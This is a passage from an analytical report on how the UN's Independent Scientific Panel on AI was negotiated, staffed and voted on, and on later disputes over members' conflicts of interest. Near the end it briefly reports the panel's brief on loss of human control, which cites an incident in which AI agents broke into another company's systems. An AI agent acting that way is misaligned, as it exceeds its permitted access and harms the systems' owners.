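| 26 August | Final resolution | The same, with the nationality limit and governments' nominations restored. |

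Developing countries mostly negotiated as one bloc, the Group of 77 and China. In March the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a structure much like that of the IPCC, the climate panel. Government representatives would sit in a plenary and elect a bureau, and independent scientists, chosen on merit, would staff the working groups. The bloc "strongly" rejected a selection committee, which it thought unnecessary if governments elected the bureau themselves.

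Tony Oweke negotiated for the developing countries before he joined the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence", while his own side wanted more say in nominating experts. He was a party to the dispute, but the drafts fit his account, since governments' role in choosing the experts grows and shrinks from one draft to the next. He also says that nearly everyone agreed on protecting the panel from large technology companies.

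Outside groups preferred different drafts. The International Chamber of Commerce, which represents business, liked the zero draft's committee of 20 because it would be small and quick (ICC (2025)). Campaigners preferred the appointment committee in the first revision. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* explains how that committee would work. When the ambassadors dropped it in June, Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025) called the new text "a clear regression" that gave states too large a role. The Group of 77 could not support the new text either, because the group wanted more for member states, particularly developing countries.

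On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) circulated what they called the final draft and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object. Under this "silence procedure", a text counts as agreed if no government objects. The Assembly adopted a different text nearly six weeks later, so at least one government presumably objected, though it isn't clear which. The Group of 77 had the most obvious reason to want governments' nominations restored.

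The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) required the Secretary-General to publish criteria, hold an open call and recommend 40 people for their "outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields, with a balance of regions and sexes. He could recommend no more than two people of the same nationality or from the same institution, and no UN employees, although Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, had held a seat on the advisory body. He also had to give "due consideration to nominations from Member States".

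The Assembly did not define "due consideration". Governments could nominate candidates, but they had no reserved seats and could not require that their nominees be appointed. That was much less than the Group of 77 had asked for in March. Campaign groups got even less, because the final text mentions only nominations from governments, while the June drafts had also given "other nominations" the same consideration.

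### From 2,600 applications to 40 names

The UN accepted applications for 37 days, from 25 September to 31 October 2025, two weeks longer than it had given candidates for the advisory body. The posts were unpaid and lasted three years. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, applicants had to fill in a form in English and email a CV of at most three pages. The UN would not consider anyone who skipped either step, so even a government's nominee had to apply personally. The English requirement may have discouraged some people from applying. Command of English had also helped to predict which countries supplied authors to the IPCC.

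The list of relevant fields ran from generative models and robotics to agriculture, online harms and international law. Specialists in AI alignment and in satellite data were both eligible.

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the panel's 40 seats, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, and about 1.5 percent were accepted. The advisory body had taken roughly 2 percent of its nominees. The IPCC took nearly 18 percent for its seventh assessment, though many of its candidates had already been through some kind of selection in their own countries.

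Three UN bodies reviewed the applications: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO, and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which Gill heads. In *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, Guterres called this an "independent review", though it was independent of governments and not of the UN. Gill's office had also selected the advisory body, and he now coordinates the panel's secretariat. Oweke says governments had been unwilling to entrust the secretariat to that office and wanted to draw on the wider UN system instead. The UN responded by adding staff from ITU and UNESCO under Gill's coordination.

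The UN published its criteria and the number of applicants, but not the shortlist or the reviewers' scores. Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026, which gave delegations eight days to look into them before the Assembly voted. Few diplomats had probably heard of most of the nominees.

### Where the members work

The United Nations gives a nationality and a short biography for each member. Sorted by the first affiliation in the biography, they compare with the advisory body like this:

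| Kind of institution | Advisory body, 2023 | Scientific panel, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| University or research institute | 16 | 32 |
| Company | 6 | 7 |
| National government, parliament or court | 9 | 0 |
| Civil society group or foundation | 4 | 1 |
| United Nations | 1 | 0 |
| Other | 3 | 0 |

Academics' share of the seats rose from about two fifths to four fifths, and no serving officials were appointed. The wording of the two calls probably explains most of this change. In 2023 the UN expressly welcomed officials and wanted policy advice, whereas in 2025 it asked for scientific expertise. On the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel, by contrast, governments chose the members themselves, and officials held more than half of the filled seats.

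The seven members from companies are:

- Joëlle Barral, who leads AI research at Google DeepMind and is listed under France
- Maximilian Nickel, a research director at Meta, listed under Germany
- Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce, listed under Italy
- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, who runs a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, listed under Ethiopia
- Román Orús, a co-founder of Multiverse Computing, listed under Spain
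- Awa Bousso Dramé, the chief executive of CoastGIS, listed under Cabo Verde
- Maria Ressa, a co-founder of the news site Rappler, listed under the Philippines.

OpenAI had a seat on the advisory body but has none here, and neither does Anthropic.

Some of the 32 classifications in the academic row are debatable. Andrei Neznamov is counted as a researcher because his biography starts with Russia's AI Research Institute, but he is also a managing director at Sberbank, a state-owned bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. Counting him under the bank would bring the number of company members to eight. Jian Wang has directed Zhejiang Lab, a research institute, since 2023, but he also founded Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing business of the Chinese company Alibaba. Two others work for national research bodies, Qinghua Lu at CSIRO in Australia and Leslie Teo at AI Singapore,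 where he leads work on a language model for Southeast Asia. Carlos Coello Coello's biography describes his research but names no current employer.

The members have 37 nationalities between them. Twelve are from Asia (including the Middle East), twelve from Europe (including Russia), eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, three from North America and one from Oceania. The advisory body had six members from Africa and the same number as the panel from every other region. Its remaining member, Gill, was listed without a country. Neither call set regional quotas, but the results are so similar that the officials may well have had rough targets in mind.

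Nationality is a poor guide to where the members work:

| Member | Listed under | Workplace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hoda Heidari | Iran | Carnegie Mellon University, United States |
| Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | Princeton University, United States |
| Aleksandra Korolova | Latvia | Princeton University, United States |
| Alvitta Ottley | Saint Kitts and Nevis | Washington University in St. Louis, United States |
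| Rita Orji | Nigeria | Dalhousie University, Canada |
| Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | ETH Zurich, Switzerland |
| Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | University of Luxembourg |
| Anna Korhonen | Finland | University of Cambridge, United Kingdom |
| Mark Coeckelbergh | Belgium | University of Vienna, Austria |

Only two of the 40 members are listed as American, Vipin Kumar of the University of Minnesota and Martha Palmer of the University of Colorado. But at least ten work mainly for an American university or company, counting Google DeepMind as American because of its owner. Four of the eight African members are professors in Europe or North America. ETH Zurich has two professors on the panel, the most any institution could have, although no member is Swiss.

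The nationality limit therefore restricted the number of Americans far more than the number of people employed by American institutions. The affiliation limit did little to restrict the latter, because there are many American institutions and each could have as many as two people on the panel.

### Which members did governments nominate?

The UN has published the members' nationalities but not the names that governments put forward. IISD, a research institute that reports on UN negotiations, listed "two nominations" each for China, Germany and the United States, but apparently meant only that two members had each nationality. *UN establishes global AI scientific panel; US votes no, Türkiye secures seat*, published by the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, treated the physicist Melahat Bilge Demirköz's place on the panel as a national success. She may have had the Turkish government's support,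 or she may have applied on her own.

Public evidence of a nomination exists for one member, Neznamov. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* calls him "the expert nominated by the Russian Federation". The phrase comes from a press officer's summary of a speech by Ukraine, which was not a neutral party, but Neznamov's official positions make the claim believable.

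Several other members would have been natural choices for their governments to nominate. Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chairs the Japanese government's expert committee on AI strategy. India had already given Balaraman Ravindran several official roles, and Barral had served on France's commission on generative AI. But the UN's reviewers also had good reason to pick all three without any prompting from governments.

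In other cases a nomination seems unlikely. A professor who works in Pittsburgh would have been an odd choice for Iran. The United States probably had not lobbied for Kumar and Palmer, since it voted against the whole list a few months after applications closed.

The panel's membership is weak evidence of what governments want in an expert, because it mostly reflects the preferences of three UN bodies and the Secretary-General, within limits that governments set. If the UN published the nominations, anyone could check whether governments' candidates had a better than one-in-65 chance of being chosen.

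### The vote of 12 February 2026

The Assembly had created the panel in August 2025 without a vote, though the United States could have requested one. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* records that the United States requested a vote that same day on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and was the only country to vote against it.

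Six months later, the United States asked for a vote on the list of members. The Assembly approved it 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote.

The United States objected mainly to the panel's existence. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Her government would not "cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. That month, the United States also kept its name off the new Safety Report.

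Lovelace also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. She had a point, since nobody outside the UN can tell why it chose these 40 over the other 2,560 or so candidates. But the UN had published more about this selection than any of the summit hosts had about theirs. A fuller account would probably not have persuaded a government that thought the UN should not have such a panel at all.

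Ukraine supported the panel but abstained because of one candidate, Neznamov. Its delegate expressed "serious reservations" about him, citing his close links with Russian institutions and his role at the state-owned bank, which the delegate said raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly was voting on all 40 candidates together, so Ukraine could not oppose only him. Negotiators had removed the words "closed list" from the resolution in June, but the list was closed in practice. Mexico praised the list's "solid balance" and regretted that a vote had been forced on it as a whole.

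Most of the supporters said what they wanted the panel to do next. China asked it to make capacity-building (help for countries with less expertise) a "core issue" and to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. The Group of 77 (2026) credited Guterres with broad geographical representation and regretted the vote. Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and 15 other countries, called on the members to protect the panel's scientific excellence and independence. Ukraine was one of the 15, although it had abstained.

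Britain's delegate was more specific, urging the members to agree among themselves on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish these procedures. Britain had itself written the equivalent rules for the Safety Report before that report's panel of nominees first met. The General Assembly had given the UN panel almost no such rules. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague resolution "out of political expediency".

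### The members elect Bengio and Ressa

On 3 March 2026 the panel held its first meeting, by video, and elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. The resolution required one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The Group of 77 had asked for member states to elect the panel's bureau, and the zero draft would have had the Secretary-General appoint both chairs. From June 2025, the drafts gave the choice to the panel's members. Governments still had an indirect say, because they had approved the 40 people who could vote and stand.

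Bengio's election is some evidence against the idea that he owes his prominence to governments that share his fears, because the panel's own members elected him, whereas Britain and South Korea had picked him directly. But the members had little time to get to know each other, and a group meeting for the first time on a video call tends to elect well-known people, such as a Turing Award winner and a Nobel Peace Prize laureate. Bengio's work for Britain had also added to his reputation and given him experience that few other members could match.

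Together, Bengio and Ressa cover both sides of the old argument over whether AI meetings should focus on extinction risk or present harms. Bengio signed the statement on extinction risk from AI. Ressa is known for her work against disinformation, though she was also due to speak at the separate safety conference in Paris.

### Regional balance and expertise

A 40-seat panel has little room to balance regions, sexes and disciplines and still include the world's best experts. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) proposed dividing the work between two bodies. Governments would elect a council of 40 states, with three or four places for each region and a custom of always including the leading AI countries. This council would approve the experts and the annual report. A separate committee of 15 to 20 experts would write the report, and it would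 exclude anyone who was employed by a company or government or earned substantial consulting fees from one.

Their plan would have removed much of the need for the experts' committee to represent the world. It would also have excluded Barral, Nickel, Savarese, Tadesse and Neznamov. But two thirds of the council could have amended the text, giving governments the power over it that richer countries were trying to avoid.

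The Assembly instead asked one group to be both representative and expert. There are political and scientific reasons for doing so. Oweke argues that governments accept a scientific body more readily when it reflects a range of national circumstances, and that findings from scientists entirely cut off from governments may be useless to policymakers. The vote gives his argument some support, because the Group of 77 cited geographical breadth when it backed the list. The scientific reason is that a panel on the effects of AI needs people who know how it works in a Ugandan hospital or in a language with little written text, and few people in California have that knowledge.

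The argument against the selection rules is that they leave little room for expertise on the most advanced models. That expertise is concentrated in a few companies and universities, most of them American, but the panel can include only two Americans, and its list of fields includes agriculture and health. With 2,600 applicants, though, reviewers probably seldom had to pick a weak candidate over a strong one because of nationality. The rules are more likely to have weakened the panel's mix of specialities than the quality of its members, and the panel can consult outside experts to fill gaps.

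The regional balance is also weaker than it looks, because the rule is based on nationality and not on where members work. If Senegalese or Egyptian members are there to bring knowledge of conditions in their countries, a professor at Princeton or Zurich can do this only in part. Some members have kept strong ties. Bissyandé, for example, co-founded an AI centre at a university in Burkina Faso. But a government that wanted expertise from inside its own region might reasonably feel it got too little.

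### Members' interests and the panel's funders

In early June 2025 the negotiators were proposing that candidates only be "encouraged" to disclose conflicts of interest, but by the end of the month they had made disclosure compulsory. The final resolution requires candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts when they apply, and members to do so throughout their term. It does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, and it does not bar people who have a conflict or make them stand aside from particular topics.

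The first serious complaint about the panel's disclosure of funding and interests came in July 2026, when the panel released its preliminary report. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, noted that the report named the panel's funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but did not include amounts, conditions or declarations of members' interests. Virginia Dignum had sat on the advisory body that proposed the panel, so she was not hostile to it. She and her co-authors stressed that the gaps were "not evidence of capture".

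Tucker and colleagues also compared the panel with other scientific bodies. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. They wanted the UN panel to publish itemised declarations and set up a committee with rules on when members must step aside. They also asked for a published method for reaching conclusions and handling disagreement. Britain had made much the same request in February.

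All three governments that fund the panel have a citizen on it, and Germany has two. This probably means little, because the United States also has two and is not listed as a funder, and almost any large country was likely to get a seat.

The dispute sharpened on 25 September 2026, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had also financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose technology the panel assesses. The article also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. Byline Times had earlier made a similar charge in its investigation into who had funded the people around Britain's AI taskforce.

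An acknowledged conflict does not necessarily break the rules, because the resolution calls for members to declare their interests, not to be free of them. A tie to a donor is also less direct than a salary. Oweke had already pointed out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, which the UN disclosed when it announced their names. Anyone can look up Nickel's employer, but a grant or an advisory post may appear only in a declaration that the UN does not publish. Publishing the declarations would settle most of the argument.

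Some critics connect the panel's membership with its choice of subjects. In July, Tucker and colleagues observed that the emphasis on frontier AI and catastrophic risk matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The first thematic brief, in September, was about AI agents and the loss of human control, and used as its example an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) asked why the panel had picked this case over all others, and argued that it was an ordinary failure of corporate security.

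Outsiders can only guess how much Bengio influenced the choice of topic, because the panel has published neither minutes nor a method for choosing topics. His influence is a natural explanation, since he has warned about loss of control for years. But he is one of 40 members and co-chairs the panel with a journalist, and the incident was prominent enough that a panel without him might have chosen it too. The brief also included the caveats that experts disagree about extinction and that no reliable estimate of its likelihood exists.

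Bengio's roles outside the UN have drawn similar questions. Kahl (2026), in *One Expert, Many Seats*, reported in November that Britain had given notice in April 2025 of a £720,000 contract for Bengio's institute, Mila, without inviting other bids. The first reason the government gave was its "unique relationship" with him as chair of the Safety Report. He has also joined the advisory board of a British research programme that funds a project he leads at his non-profit, LawZero. Kahl accepts that each role may be properly governed on its own, but asks who checks how the roles fit together. The UN's disclosure rule ought to cover such interests, but only the UN would see what he disclosed.

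The members' terms run until 11 February 2029. The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms of reference, including how members are chosen, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in its session that begins in September 2027.
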